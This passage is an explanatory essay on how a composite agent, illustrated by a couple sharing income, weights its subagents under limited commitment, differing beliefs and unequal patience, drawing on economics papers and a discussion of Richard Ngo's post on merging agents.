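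The couple thus gets nearly nine-tenths of the possible gain from sharing, even without a court to enforce it. It loses the rest because the partners' consumption still changes whenever one replaces the other as the most recently rich.

### Equal incomes, opposite splits

The table below follows the couple through six years, with starting weights of 1 each.

| Year | Incomes | Ana's weight | Ben's weight | Ana consumes | Ben consumes |
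|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Equal | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | Ana is rich | 1.355 | 1 | 1.151 | 0.849 |
| 2 | Equal | 1.355 | 1 | 1.151 | 0.849 |
| 3 | Ben is rich | 1.355 | 1.837 | 0.849 | 1.151 |
| 4 | Equal | 1.355 | 1.837 | 0.849 | 1.151 |
| 5 | Ana is rich | 2.489 | 1.837 | 1.151 | 0.849 |

Ana and Ben's circumstances are the same in year 2 and year 4: their incomes, their tastes, the odds for every later year and their prospects if they separate. Yet Ben gives Ana 0.151 in year 2, and she gives him 0.151 in year 4. In year 0 they had these same incomes, and neither gave anything. So nobody could predict which of them would pay from their present circumstances without knowing their past.

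The weights never fall. Ana's weight drops relative to Ben's in year 3 because his grows past hers. Over a long life, both weights grow without limit while their ratio goes back and forth between 1.355 and 0.738.

The payments partly resemble a loan. Ana gives Ben 0.349 in year 1, and he starts to pay her back in year 2. But if Ben has another poor year before his first rich one, he receives 0.349 again and his later payments don't increase. When his rich year comes, anything he still owed is cancelled and Ana becomes the one who pays. Ligon and colleagues describe both the resemblance to a loan and its limits in a similar example, where each household occasionally loses half its income.

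Koeppl calls this amnesia. A binding constraint fixes what the constrained partner must get, and the best way to provide that amount doesn't depend on the couple's history. In the example, the only part of the past that matters is who was rich last. Once each partner has been rich, the starting weights no longer matter, so a couple that began with an even split behaves exactly like one that began by favouring Ana.

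Past income can even outweigh present need in determining which household pays the other. Ligon and colleagues consider households with three possible income levels and a discount factor low enough that the intervals don't overlap. Suppose one household has a high income and the other a low one, and the next year the first drops to a middle income while the second stays low. The low-income household then pays the middle-income one. With full insurance, the payment would go the other way.

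### More than two subagents

With three or more members, any two whose constraints are slack keep the same relative weights. If a third has to get more to stay, the others all consume less, and when everyone has logarithmic utility, their consumption falls by the same percentage. Ligon and colleagues describe a village under these rules as having winners but no losers. A member's share shrinks only by as much as it takes to keep somebody else from leaving, not as a penalty for a bad harvest.

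A constrained household's share of the total weight can still fall if others need larger increases in the same year, though it falls by less than the shares of unconstrained households. This happens often in a large group, because each year several members may have done well enough to consider leaving. If a member has one good year followed by ordinary ones, its share will gradually fall as others have good years and their weights increase.

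Saving would complicate this. Ligon and colleagues point out that stored wealth can serve as a bond that a member would lose by leaving. But if members keep their savings when they leave, saving improves their outside options and may reduce the group's insurance.

### How patient the subagents have to be

The even split failed because Ana's future losses from leaving, at −0.2466, were smaller than her immediate gain of 0.4055. More patience makes the future losses count for more. If δ is the discount factor, an even split can sustain itself when

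0.4055 − 0.0959 × δ/(1 − δ) ≤ 0

which requires δ to be at least about 0.81.

Kocherlakota (1996), in *Implications of Efficient Risk Sharing without Commitment*, finds a threshold of this kind for two agents with the same tastes and symmetric incomes that always add up to the same total, as Ana's and Ben's do. In the long run, incomplete insurance is never efficient if the agents are patient enough and always efficient if they aren't. In his working paper, the test for enough patience is whether an even division of the total can sustain itself. If it can't, no other constant division can, because the partner with less would be quicker to leave.

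Above the threshold, the weights may have to move at first, but then they stop. Suppose the discount factor is 0.85 and the couple starts by giving Ana 1.1 and Ben 0.9 every year. Ben accepts this until the first year he is rich. His share then rises to 0.98, which is just enough to keep him, and neither partner's constraint ever binds again. With this discount factor, any constant split that gives each partner between 0.98 and 1.02 would last.

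A steady 0.95 would not last, even though it beats the average of 0.909 from living alone. Kocherlakota proves that, however patient the agents are, there is always a division that would make both better off at the outset but that one of them would still abandon in a good year.

Below the threshold the movement never ends. Kocherlakota shows that the chances of finding an agent at each level of promised utility settle into a fixed pattern, which is the same wherever the agents began, but the agents themselves keep moving around within it. For Ana and Ben, the full range looks like this:

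| Discount factor | Best plan the couple can sustain |
|---|---|
| Below about 0.56 | No sharing at all |
| From about 0.56 to just under 0.72 | Some sharing, with the split moving part of the way back towards even in equal-income years |
| From just under 0.72 to about 0.81 | Whoever was rich last keeps the larger share until the other is rich |
| Above about 0.81 | An even split for good |

These thresholds depend on the incomes. In the example by Ligon and colleagues, where each household has only a one-in-ten chance of losing half its income, full insurance requires a discount factor above 0.965, and no insurance is possible below 0.855. The thresholds are high because a household that rarely needs help loses little by giving it up. Kocherlakota similarly finds that riskier incomes make full insurance easier to sustain, provided the best possible income stays the same, because they make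 going without insurance worse. A stronger dislike of risk has the same effect.

The endless movement also requires that both partners be free to leave. If Ben were bound and only Ana could leave, with the discount factor back at 0.72, her first rich year would raise her consumption to about 1.045 for life. This is less than the 1.151 she gets when Ben can leave too, because a permanent increase can be smaller than one that ends with Ben's next good year. Kocherlakota shows that when only one side lacks commitment, some constant division is always sustainable and the agents eventually reach one.

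### Carrying the weights forward

Economists usually solve long-run planning problems one period at a time, using a Bellman equation. This method requires that today's options depend only on the past and present, for example how much wealth is left. Participation constraints violate this requirement. Whether Ana will hand over 0.349 this year depends on what the couple will do in later years, so the couple can't work out today's options without knowing its future choices.

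Kocherlakota gets around this by tracking how much expected utility the couple has promised Ana when each year begins. The couple then does as well as it can for Ben while keeping that promise. Marcet and Marimon (2019), in *Recursive Contracts*, track the accumulated weights instead. The two methods record the same information when the Pareto frontier is smoothly curved, because each level of promised utility then has its own ratio of weights.

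In place of the Bellman equation, Marcet and Marimon use one that combines a maximum with a minimum. Let V be the highest attainable weighted total, given this year's incomes and the weights inherited from last year. The couple finds it by choosing consumption to maximize, and new multipliers to minimize, the sum of

- each partner's utility this year, multiplied by the inherited weight plus the new multiplier,
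- minus each new multiplier times what that partner would get by leaving,
- plus the discounted expected value of V next year, with the updated weights.

Minimizing over the multipliers enforces the constraints. If a plan left Ana worse off than she would be alone, raising her multiplier would lower the total without limit, so no such plan can be the solution. If she strictly prefers to stay, her new multiplier is zero at the minimum, so her weight doesn't change.

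The method can fail where the frontier is straight, because the weights there don't identify the plan that the subagents agreed on. Cole and Kubler (2011), in *Recursive Contracts, Lotteries and Weakly Concave Pareto Sets*, extend the method to such cases. Ana and Ben don't need the extension, since logarithmic utility makes their frontier curved everywhere.

Marcet and Marimon (2009), in an earlier version of *Recursive Contracts*, also ask what the planner should do if she can reconsider partway through. If she maximizes the weighted sum using the updated weights, under the constraints that remain, she continues the original plan. If she goes back to her original weights after a constraint has bound, she generally doesn't. In year 2 of the table, weights of 1 to 1 would have the couple split its income evenly. If Ana had expected that in year 1, consuming 1.151 would not have been enough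 to keep her from leaving.

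## Moving weights compared with fixed weights under constraints

In year 2 of the table, Ana and Ben have equal incomes, and Ben gives Ana 0.151. We can explain this payment either by a goal the couple has had from the beginning or by a goal that changed in year 1. Both explanations predict the same payments in every year.

### One plan, two objectives

Judged from the start, the couple's plan has the highest equal-weight total of all the plans that neither partner would ever leave. It includes the payment in year 2 because Ana would have left in year 1 without the prospect of it. Described this way, the couple's goals never change, and every uneven split results from the constraints.

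Suppose a friend who knows nothing about the couple's past meets them in year 2. The friend can list the plans still open, which are those that neither partner would leave from year 2 on. Of these, the couple carries out the one that maximizes Ben's expected utility plus 1.355 times Ana's. Equal weights would have led to a different plan, so the couple seems to the friend to favour Ana.

The description from the outset includes Ana's constraint in year 1. The friend's description omits it, because year 1 is over, and gives Ana a higher weight. The extra 0.355 in her weight is the multiplier (or shadow price) on the omitted constraint. Suppose living alone were slightly worse for Ana in year 1, so that she would stay for 0.01 less utility. At that point on the frontier, Ben gains 1.355 units for each unit Ana gives up, so he would gain 0.01355. The equal-weight total would rise by 0.00355,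 which is 0.355 times 0.01.

Ben's shadow price in year 3 is higher, at 0.837. If he would stay for one unit less that year, Ana would gain 1.355, and the direct effect on the equal-weight total would again be 0.355. Ana would also have had more to look forward to in year 1, so she would have needed less that year to stay. Her extra 1.355 times the year-1 shadow price of 0.355 adds about 0.48, for a total of roughly 0.837. A constraint's shadow price therefore includes the value of changing what the subagents expected earlier.

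This is why Marcet and Marimon can treat accumulated multipliers as a summary of previous commitments. Brendon and Ellison (2015), in *Time-Consistent Institutional Design*, separate the two effects of such a commitment. They study governments, but the separation works for couples too. Promising Ana a good year 2 helps the couple in year 1, because it makes her willing to share. By year 2, keeping the promise has only a downside. Brendon and Ellison prove that once the promises are given, the rest of the choice is time-consistent, meaning that whatever was best earlier is still best later.

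For Ana and Ben, the promise is that Ana can expect a utility of 0.1589 from year 2 on if incomes are equal. To give her 1.151 again, the couple needs weights of 1 to 1 if it treats that promise as binding, and 1.355 to 1 if it ignores the promise. Anyone who holds that the couple's goals are fixed therefore has to let an old promise restrict it, even though nothing it does in year 2 can make Ana leave in year 1.

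### Starting afresh when incomes are equal

Suppose the couple ignores old promises. In year 2 it uses its original weights to compare the rest of the current plan with starting again from an even split. Starting again means following the original plan as if this were year 0, so both consume 1 until somebody is rich.

| From year 2 on | Ana's expected utility | Ben's expected utility | Sum with weights 1 to 1 | Sum with weights 1.355 to 1 |
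|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the plan | 0.159 | −0.241 | −0.082 | −0.026 |
| Start again | −0.026 | −0.026 | −0.052 | −0.061 |

With the original weights, starting again is better by 0.030, so the couple abandons the plan it judged best in year 0 using those same weights. With the updated weights, it carries on with the plan, but its ranking in year 2 then depends on who was rich in year 1. The couple therefore can't both carry out its best plan and avoid favouring someone because of the past.

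Ana would not stay in year 1 for 1.151 if she expected the couple to start again in year 2 whenever incomes were equal. Her expected utility would be about 0.115 if she stayed and 0.159 if she left.

If the couple starts afresh in every equal-income year and both partners know it, whoever is rich needs more at once. Let h again be the rich partner's consumption. The other consumes 2 − h, and in equal-income years each consumes 1. All three outcomes are equally likely next year, so the rich partner stays if

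ln(h) + (0.72/0.28) × ⅓ × [ln(h) + ln(2 − h)] = 0.1589

This gives an h of about 1.226. The rich partner gets 0.204 from this year's consumption and −0.045 from the future. Under the original plan, the rich partner got 0.140 from this year's consumption and 0.018 from the future.

| | Rich partner consumes | Split in equal-income years | Average utility per year | Each partner's expected lifetime utility in year 0 |
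|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original plan | 1.151 | Whoever was rich last keeps 1.151 | −0.0115 | −0.026 |
| Starting afresh | 1.226 | 1 each | −0.0175 | −0.045 |

(The −0.0115 was rounded to −0.012 earlier.) Viewed from year 0, both partners are worse off. The loss is small, equivalent to about 0.6% of steady consumption, and starting afresh is still far better than living alone. It gives the couple equal splits more often, in every equal-income year, but a more uneven split whenever one partner is rich.

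Ana and Ben lose by forgetting because they have nowhere else to store their history. *Markov-Perfect Risk Sharing, Moral Hazard and Limited Commitment* (Karaivanov and Martin, 2018) studies an agent who buys insurance one period at a time, on terms that depend only on current output and savings. Karaivanov and Martin prove that the agent gets the same consumption as under an infinitely long contract with an insurer who can commit. Savings can replace the long-term promise because they reflect every good and bad year so far. The result requires that insurers can enter freely and that both sides earn the same return on savings. It also assumes that the parties can walk away only at the start of a period, before they know how much the agent has produced, whereas Ana decides after she knows she is rich.

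### Why Ana would refuse to renegotiate

The couple with its original weights would like to start again in year 2, but its members won't both consent to ending the agreement. Starting again would raise Ben's expected utility by about 0.215 and lower Ana's by about 0.185, so she refuses.

There is also no other change that both partners would accept. From year 2 on, the original plan maximizes a weighted sum of their utilities, with positive weights, over the options still open. An alternative that was better for both would have a higher sum, so none exists. Marimon and Werner (2021), in *The envelope theorem, Euler and Bellman equations, without differentiability*, prove a related result for partnerships without uncertainty. If the partners solve their problem again at a later date, starting from the weights and promised utilities they have reached, the new continuation combined with what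 they have already done is still optimal from the beginning.

Starting afresh does worse on this test. In any year when their incomes are equal, a couple that has been starting afresh could agree to remember from then on who was rich last. Each partner's expected utility would rise from −0.045 to −0.026, so both would vote for the change.

So the only reasons to break the original plan are that Ben would gain and that the equal-weight total would rise, and neither partner is trying to maximize that total. If the couple is only an arrangement between Ana and Ben, nobody has both the power and the wish to go back to the old weights. If the couple acts on a judgment of its own, that judgment has to change for the couple to keep to the plan.

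### Which arrangements the subagents can trust

Richard Ngo, an independent researcher formerly at OpenAI, raised the question of trust in a 2025 post about agents made up of cooperating and competing subagents. He objected to the standard view that expected-utility maximizers who join together will form another one, whose utility function is a weighted average of theirs. He argued that such an average has no mechanism for respecting each party's interests separately after they merge.

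One commenter disagreed, arguing that two parties who merge should end up on the Pareto frontier, since otherwise they could find a merger that was better for both. The commenter wrote that the mergers that reach the frontier are "exactly those that output a EUM agent" (an expected-utility maximizer). Bargaining determines which point they reach. If that point lies on a straight stretch of the frontier, they toss a coin to decide which maximizer to become.

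Ngo replied with the example of a marriage. If the spouses divide up the decisions and can't always consult each other, some of their choices will clash, and they will fall short of the frontier. They could reach it by making one spouse a dictator who takes account of the other's utility. But the other would object, because the dictator would have no incentive to keep doing so. Each spouse will therefore want to keep some power, even if the result is less efficient. Ngo said he was considering only mergers that the existing agents can build out of their own decisions.

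The commenter uses "the frontier" for every outcome the parties could reach if someone carried out their agreement for them, and Ngo uses it for the outcomes they can reach while each looks after its own interests. For Ana and Ben, the commenter's set includes the even split for life, which has an average utility of 0. Ngo's set excludes that split, and the best plan in it, judged with equal weights in year 0, averages −0.0115.

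The commenter is right about Ana and Ben on the larger set. Any efficient plan there has constant weights, and one expected-utility maximizer could carry it out. Part of the argument also holds on the smaller set. That set has no dents either, so its best plan still maximizes a fixed weighted sum, as the description from the outset shows. But this doesn't mean the couple should hand its decisions to an agent with those fixed weights, because the agent would start again in year 2 and Ana, knowing this, would not accept 1.151 in year 1. An agent that can be relied on not to start again has the power to commit, which Ana and Ben lack.

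Ana and Ben's plan is Pareto optimal among the plans they can sustain, so Pareto optimality still works as a conception of rationality when applied to those plans. This also qualifies Ngo's claim that his setting calls for a different conception. How much the set of sustainable plans differs from the full set depends on patience. With a discount factor above about 0.81, the even split sustains itself and the commenter's merger needs no enforcement. Ngo's objection applies to Ana and Ben because their discount factor is 0.72.

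Ngo also argues from incentive compatibility. A procedure is incentive-compatible if each party does best by following it honestly. Averaging the subagents' utilities requires knowing them, and Ngo points out that in general the only way to find out is to ask. But a subagent that expects to gain by exaggerating will exaggerate. Ngo therefore expects subagents to agree on procedures that work without trust, such as having one cut the cake and the other choose a piece.

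Lying and leaving are separate problems. Ana and Ben know each other's incomes and tastes perfectly, yet their weights still move, so honesty alone would not keep the weights fixed. And parties who could bind themselves might still misreport their utilities beforehand.

Another commenter proposed a way for computer programs to bind themselves. The two parties jointly supervise the construction of a new agent, check that it runs the agreed code, then hand over their resources and shut down, so neither can leave the agreement later. Ngo accepted that this could work where a party's code contains an explicit utility function, but not where the code is an uninterpretable neural network. Even with explicit functions, he thought a party might first alter itself to want more if that would improve its bargaining position. This last reply is about a party lying, which is a different problem from the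 one the proposal addresses. If the proposal worked for Ana and Ben, they would gain the remaining 0.0115 a year and their weights would stop moving.

### Straight frontiers and lotteries

Ngo's main example was a cake and two agents whose utility is proportional to how much of it they get, so their Pareto frontier is a straight line. A merged agent with fixed weights gives all the cake to one of them or, if the weights balance, doesn't care how it is divided. Ngo thought these outcomes were unsatisfactory. He added that if the agents tossed a coin for the cake, the loser would have a strong incentive to back out.

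A critic replied that agents with such utilities don't object to all-or-nothing outcomes. If cake is sometimes cheaper to make for one of them and sometimes for the other, they can give it all to whoever is cheaper to supply. Each then expects more cake than a fixed half share would provide. Ngo agreed, but said the solution fails once the bargaining is even slightly less idealized.

Limited commitment makes straight frontiers harder to handle, because the weights no longer determine what must be done to keep a promise. In an example adapted from Cole and Kubler's two-period one, Ben owes Ana one hour of gardening over two days and dislikes each minute equally. The shadow price that makes him just willing to work is 1 per hour. He works half an hour on the first day. On the second day, someone who knows only the price can't tell how much he still owes, because at that price he is indifferent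 between no work, half an hour and a full hour. Only half an hour would fulfill the promise exactly.

In Marimon and Werner's version, two partners with linear utilities divide a fixed income every year, and one of them stays only if she receives a certain amount on average. Her weight rises until it equals her partner's. Every division then gives the same weighted total, so a couple guided by the weights alone could give her nothing every year without lowering that total. Marimon and Werner fix this by carrying the promised utilities forward along with the weights.

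Cole and Kubler carry forward less information. They study frontiers with dents, which arise when some choices are all-or-nothing, and where lotteries fill the dents with straight stretches. With one principal and one agent, each stretch has one end that is better for the agent and one that is better for the principal. At the end of each period, a public lottery picks one of these ends, with odds that make the agent's expected utility match what the principal promised. After that, the parties need to remember only the weights and which end the lottery picked.

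This also answers Ngo's worry about the loser of a coin toss, at least where the answer is feasible. In Cole and Kubler's model, the agent's incentive constraint must hold both before and after the lottery. The lottery can therefore include only results that the agent would accept after losing, which rules out the worse end of the stretch if it would make the agent leave.

Fixed weights don't help much in choosing the odds. If an expected-utility maximizer's weights match the slope of the straight stretch, it is indifferent between the two ends of that stretch, and so between all lotteries over them. It can toss a fair coin, but it has no more reason to toss a fair one than a biased one. The reason to use particular odds is again a promise to one of the subagents.

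### Judging the plan from other dates

So far we have evaluated plans from year 0. Economists call a plan that is best from the first period a Ramsey plan, after Frank Ramsey, and some have asked why that period should get special treatment.

One of Brendon and Ellison's examples shows why one might worry. A fifth of the population always has an income of 1, while the rest have a 1% chance each year of an income of 10 and otherwise also get 1. A government that weights everyone equally runs a common insurance scheme, which at first raises the permanently poor almost to the average income of 1.072. But because anyone can leave the scheme, the government also has to promise future consumption to those who have had a good year, and these promises accumulate. After about 200 years the permanently poor receive nothing from the scheme, although the economy is the same as at the start and the government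 still weights everyone equally.

Brendon and Ellison propose a weaker test than requiring promises to be best in the first period. A set of promises passes if, at every date, there is no alternative that the current government and all its successors would prefer to switch to. The Ramsey plan in the insurance example eventually fails this test. But the test applies the Pareto principle to governments at different dates, not to citizens. The citizens would not all agree to the switch, for the same reason that Ana would not agree to start again.

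*Time-Consistently Undominated Policies* (Brendon and Ellison, 2018), which replaces the earlier paper, also requires the government to choose the best option from any set that gives rise to no inconsistency. Under plans that meet its requirements, the multipliers on past promises fade at roughly the government's discount rate, whereas under a Ramsey plan they persist.

If we extend the earlier test to Ana and Ben, their plan passes. In any year when one partner is rich, equal weights select the continuation that the plan prescribes, because the binding constraint makes that continuation independent of earlier years. So there will always be future years in which the couple would refuse to switch, and no alternative can be better at every date. The plan conflicts with the original weights only in equal-income years.

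The plan passes the test, but other plans may also be reasonable. *Dynamic Rawlsian policy* (Ellison and Brendon, 2020) suggests choosing a policy without knowing when it will take effect. For Ana and Ben, we can interpret this as maximizing their average utility over the long run instead of their expected utility from year 0. Among rules that depend only on who was rich last and how long ago, the best one gives a rich partner a share of about 1.160. That share falls to 1.131 after one equal-income year and 1.105 after two, and keeps shrinking towards 1 until somebody is rich again.

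Average utility under this rule is about −0.0111, slightly better than the original plan's −0.0115. But expected lifetime utility as of year 0 is slightly worse, at −0.0265 for each partner instead of −0.0259. Each year the gap between the partners' weights shrinks to 0.72 times its previous size, where 0.72 is the couple's discount factor, in line with Brendon and Ellison's result. Giving up the special status of year 0 doesn't bring back fixed weights, because Ana's weight still jumps when she is rich and now also drifts in years when nothing happens.

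## Weights that move for other reasons: beliefs and patience

Suppose a court enforces whatever Ana and Ben sign, so that neither can ever leave. In the income example, where they agree on the probability of every event and discount the future at the same rate, their weights would then stay where they started. If they disagree about the probabilities, or if one of them is more patient, the weights move even under a binding plan.

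### A bet on the colour of a cake

Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, consider people who jointly buy or build an agent, such as a robot, to act for all of them. In their example, a robot will divide a cake that two people, whom we can call Ana and Ben, are about to receive. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none, and neither cares what colour it is. But Ana is 90% sure the cake will be red, and Ben is 90% sure it will be green.

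They could tell the robot to halve the cake, which gives each of them 20. Or they could tell it to give Ana the whole cake if it is red and Ben the whole cake if it is green. Ana and Ben then each expect 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer the bet.

A robot with fixed weights can't carry out this bet. Suppose it looks at the cake and then maximizes r times Ana's utility plus (1 − r) times Ben's. Giving Ana everything scores 30r, giving Ben everything scores 30(1 − r), and halving scores 20. The colour doesn't affect these scores. The robot gives Ana the whole cake if r is above ⅔, gives it to Ben if r is below ⅓, and halves it in between.

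The remaining cases are ties. If r is exactly ⅔, the robot is indifferent between giving Ana the whole cake and splitting it equally, so it could choose by colour, giving her all of it when the colour is red and half when it is green. Ana would then expect 29, but Ben would expect only 18. At r = ⅓ their positions are reversed. Critch and Russell conclude that every policy with fixed weights is worse than the bet for at least one of them.

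### Each weight times a probability

Critch and Russell's main theorem describes what the robot has to do instead. At every point it maximizes a weighted sum in which each person's weight is

starting weight × the probability that this person gave to what the robot has since observed.

The probability takes the robot's own actions as given. The robot also has to judge each person's prospects by that person's own beliefs. A policy is Pareto-optimal if and only if it follows this rule for some pair of starting weights. Critch (2017) had already derived the same rule in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*.

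With equal starting weights, a red cake changes the weights to 0.9 for Ana and 0.1 for Ben. Giving Ana the whole cake then scores 27, halving it scores 20 and giving Ben the whole cake scores 3, so the robot gives it all to Ana. If each had been only 60% sure, a red cake would still have changed the weights, to 0.6 and 0.4, but the scores would have been 18, 20 and 12, and the robot would have halved the cake.

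The earlier choice between two flats shows why beliefs matter. There, the chance of Ana's promotion couldn't affect which plan was better, because both partners put it at one in four. Suppose Ana now says one in two, while Ben still says one in four. With starting weights of 1 to 1,

advantage of P over Q = ½ × (7 − 8) + ¼ × (6.5 − 5) = −0.125.

When they agreed on the odds, the advantage was +0.125. The couple now plans from the start to take the flat near Ana's work if she gets the promotion, exactly as if her weight in that event were twice Ben's, and they carry out the plan when the promotion comes.

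Critch and Russell prove the theorem by imagining an initial coin toss. Heads means that Ana's picture of the world is correct and only her utility counts, and tails means the same for Ben. The chance of heads is Ana's starting weight. The robot never sees the coin, but a red cake is more likely after heads, so seeing one raises the probability of heads from 50% to 90% by Bayes' rule. This probability is Ana's new weight. In effect, the robot is settling a bet between Ana and Ben. Critch says that the process resembles Bayesian updating algebraically but has quite a different meaning.

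The assumption of common beliefs is the only premise behind constant weights that fails here. The couple still ranks every plan by a single function, the sum of the partners' expected utilities, each calculated with that partner's own beliefs and multiplied by their starting weight. This ranking satisfies the four axioms and ex ante Pareto, and the couple sticks to its plans. But the couple's utility function is state-dependent, meaning the value of an outcome depends on the event. For example, "Ana eats the cake" is worth more to the couple when the cake is red. We could describe the couple as thinking red and green equally likely and having a utility function with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 after red, and 0.1 and 0.9 after green.

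These weights can move much further than the ones that exit threats produced. Suppose a cake arrives every week, and neither partner ever changes the odds they give for the next cake's colour. After two red cakes, Ana's weight is 81 times Ben's. If the third cake is green, her weight is still 9 times his, so she eats that one too. Ben agreed to this at the start because he thought there was only a one in a hundred chance of two red cakes in a row. In the income example, the ratio of the weights stayed within a narrow range and eventually depended only on who was rich last. Here the weights depend on the colour of every cake so far, though not on who ate what.

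Such a plan depends heavily on the court. Critch and Russell note that such a contract works only if the parties remain willing to uphold it after it has settled their bets, and Ben has strong reason to abandon it after a run of red cakes. They also assume that each partner knows what the other believes and doesn't take it as a reason to reconsider. Critch calls this assumption critical, because people who bargain can be expected to change their beliefs in response to each other.

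### Unanimity that rests on disagreement

Philippe Mongin showed in 1995 that groups in the couple's position generally can't make such a bet and still have one set of probabilities and one utility for each outcome. As Dietrich (2021) summarizes the result in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, no expected-utility preferences for the group satisfy the Pareto principle when members hold different beliefs.

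We can show this with the cake by adding a raffle whose odds everyone accepts. In one arrangement, Ana gets the cake if it is red, and otherwise nobody gets it. In the other, Ana has a 90% chance of winning the cake in the raffle, and otherwise nobody gets it. Ana is indifferent between the two, and so is Ben, who gets nothing either way. The couple must then be indifferent too, by Pareto indifference, so if it gives Ana any weight, its own probability of a red cake must be 90%. The same comparison with Ben in Ana's place requires a probability of 10% if the couple gives Ben any weight. The couple can't hold both probabilities, so it would have to give one partner no weight.

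Mongin later blamed the Pareto principle. He argued that unanimity can be spurious, meaning that people agree on what to do only because their beliefs conflict. In Dietrich's example, the citizens of a state all want to leave a union of states. Some want more contact with the wider world, others want isolation, and each group thinks independence will bring what it wants.

The cake bet is a similar case. Ana's and Ben's expected utilities from the bet add up to 30 whatever the true probability of red, while halving the cake gives a total of 40. Both accept the bet only because each expects the other to lose.

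How much this objection matters depends on who is choosing. A government that cares how its citizens fare has a reason to discount their agreement, since they can't all be right. But if the couple is only an arrangement between Ana and Ben, it has no beliefs of its own, and if both want the bet, neither has a reason to block it. The objection is weaker against such a composite than against a government, unless the composite is supposed to make its own judgments.

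### Averaging beliefs instead

Economists who accept Mongin's objection weaken the Pareto principle and keep a single set of probabilities for the group. In 2004 Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler applied the principle only to options that depend on events whose probabilities everyone agrees on. They found that the group's utility must then be a weighted sum of its members' utilities, and its probabilities must be a weighted average of the members' probabilities.

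Dietrich objects that such a group does not learn properly, and illustrates this with two gentlemen deciding whether to fight a duel. Winning has a utility of 1 for each, losing has a utility of −5 for the first and 0 for the second, and not fighting has a utility of 0 for both. The group's utility is the average of theirs, which is 0.5 if the first wins and −2 if the second wins. The stronger gentleman wins, but if they are equally strong, the second wins if he has a better weapon. Both then learn that the second does not have a better weapon.

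| | Probabilities before (first stronger / second stronger / better weapon) | Probabilities after (first stronger / second stronger) | Value of a duel before | Value of a duel after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First gentleman | 0.85 / 0.05 / 0.10 | 0.94 / 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.67 |
| Second gentleman | 0.15 / 0.15 / 0.70 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Group, ordinary average | 0.50 / 0.10 / 0.40 | 0.72 / 0.28 | −0.75 | −0.19 |
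| Group, geometric average | 0.51 / 0.12 / 0.37 | 0.80 / 0.20 | −0.74 | 0.01 |

If the group that takes the ordinary average applied Bayes' rule to its original probabilities, it would reach 0.83 and 0.17, and a duel would be worth 0.08. It would therefore plan to fight if there turned out to be no better weapon. But when it instead averages the gentlemen's revised opinions, a duel is worth −0.19, and it refuses.

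A geometric average avoids this reversal. If the two gentlemen have equal influence, the group multiplies their probabilities for each possibility, takes the square root, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Learning that something is false removes some possibilities and leaves the ratios between the others unchanged, so the group ends up with the same probabilities whether it averages before or after learning.

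Dietrich proves that, with at least three possible states of the world, the only rules that meet three conditions average utilities linearly, as in Harsanyi's theorem, and probabilities geometrically. The group must update by Bayes' rule, its preferences must change continuously with its members' preferences, and it must be indifferent whenever members who share all their beliefs are indifferent. The last condition is a Pareto principle, which Dietrich makes even weaker than Gilboa and his coauthors did, because people can agree on a probability for opposite reasons. For example, people may be equally sure that Brexit harms the British economy, some because they think the government's advisers said so and were truthful, and others because they think the advisers denied it and were mistaken.

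In the cake example, Dietrich's rule with equal influence gives the couple a 50% probability for each colour. With equal weights on utility, the couple then halves the cake and turns down a bet that both partners want. The weights no longer change with evidence, because in Dietrich's theorem they can depend on the members' utilities but not on their beliefs.

Pivato and Tchouante (2022), in *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty*, question whether one theorem should determine both the group's beliefs, which they regard as a problem about evidence, and its weights, which they regard as a problem about ethics. They also describe Yves Sprumont's opposite approach, which keeps the full ex ante Pareto principle and accepts that the group's choices no longer fit expected utility with a single set of beliefs. Critch and Russell's robot follows the same approach. This seems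 better for subagents who will join an arrangement only if each expects to gain from it, because Dietrich's rule can leave them with a plan that they would all vote to replace.

### Unequal patience

A discount factor functions much like a probability in the couple's total. Jackson and Yariv (2011) draw this analogy in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, treating periods as events and discount factors as their probabilities. They also give a reason to expect unequal patience within couples. Women tend to live longer than men and to marry men older than themselves. They cite an estimate from Canadian data that the wife of a 65-year-old man has a remaining life expectancy about 50% longer than his.

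Suppose Ana's discount factor is 0.9 and Ben's is 0.8, and they share an income of 2 every year under a binding plan. If their starting weights are a and b, the couple's total weights Ana's utility in year t by a × 0.9ᵗ and Ben's by b × 0.8ᵗ. If a and b are both 1, the effective weights after ten years are 0.349 and 0.107, so Ana has about 76% of the combined weight. After twenty years she has 91%.

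Splitting consumption evenly every year would be wasteful, because Ben cares relatively more about the early years and Ana about the later ones, so they can trade. Suppose both have logarithmic utility again, and they start with weights of 1 for Ana and 2 for Ben. In year 0 Ben consumes 1.33 and Ana 0.67. They are about even in year 6, and by year 10 Ana consumes 1.24 and Ben 0.76. At the outset both prefer this plan to consuming 1 every year. But by year 20 Ben consumes only 0.32, and he would leave without the court.

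The five premises listed earlier can all hold here, but the condition of equal patience that accompanied them fails. A single function still ranks plans. It is a times Ana's discounted lifetime utility plus b times Ben's, with a and b constant. The weights move only when we restate this function at a later date in terms of each partner's discounted utility from that date onward.

### The same weights every year, or the same plan

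The couple has a problem if it returns to its starting weights each year. Jackson and Yariv illustrate this with a household of Constantine and Patience, whose daily discount factors are 0.5 and 0.8. They enjoy the same things equally and give each other equal weight. They can each have 10 units of utility on one date or 15 a day later.

| Choice, as they see it today | 10 at the earlier date | 15 a day later |
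|---|---|---|
| Today or tomorrow | 10 × (1 + 1) = 20 | 15 × (0.5 + 0.8) = 19.5 |
| Tomorrow or the day after | 10 × (0.5 + 0.8) = 13 | 15 × (0.25 + 0.64) = 13.35 |

The household takes the 10 if it is available today, but plans to wait for the 15 if both options are a day later. When tomorrow comes and the members weight each other equally again, they will take the 10 after all. Jackson and Yariv call such a household present-biased, even though neither member is. If a large group adds up its members' utilities and their discount factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the group discounts utility t periods ahead by a factor of 1/(1 + t). This is the hyperbolic discounting that economists often use to model impulsive individuals.

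The problem extends beyond weighted sums. Jackson and Yariv prove that any smooth collective utility function that respects unanimity and is time-consistent by their definition must follow the preferences of a single member. *Collective dynamic choice* (2015), the published version, therefore concludes that every Pareto-efficient method of combining the utilities is either dictatorial or time-inconsistent.

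Millner and Heal (2018), in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, reply that this definition combines properties that we should keep apart:

- Time consistency: sticking to earlier plans, which is dynamic consistency under another name.
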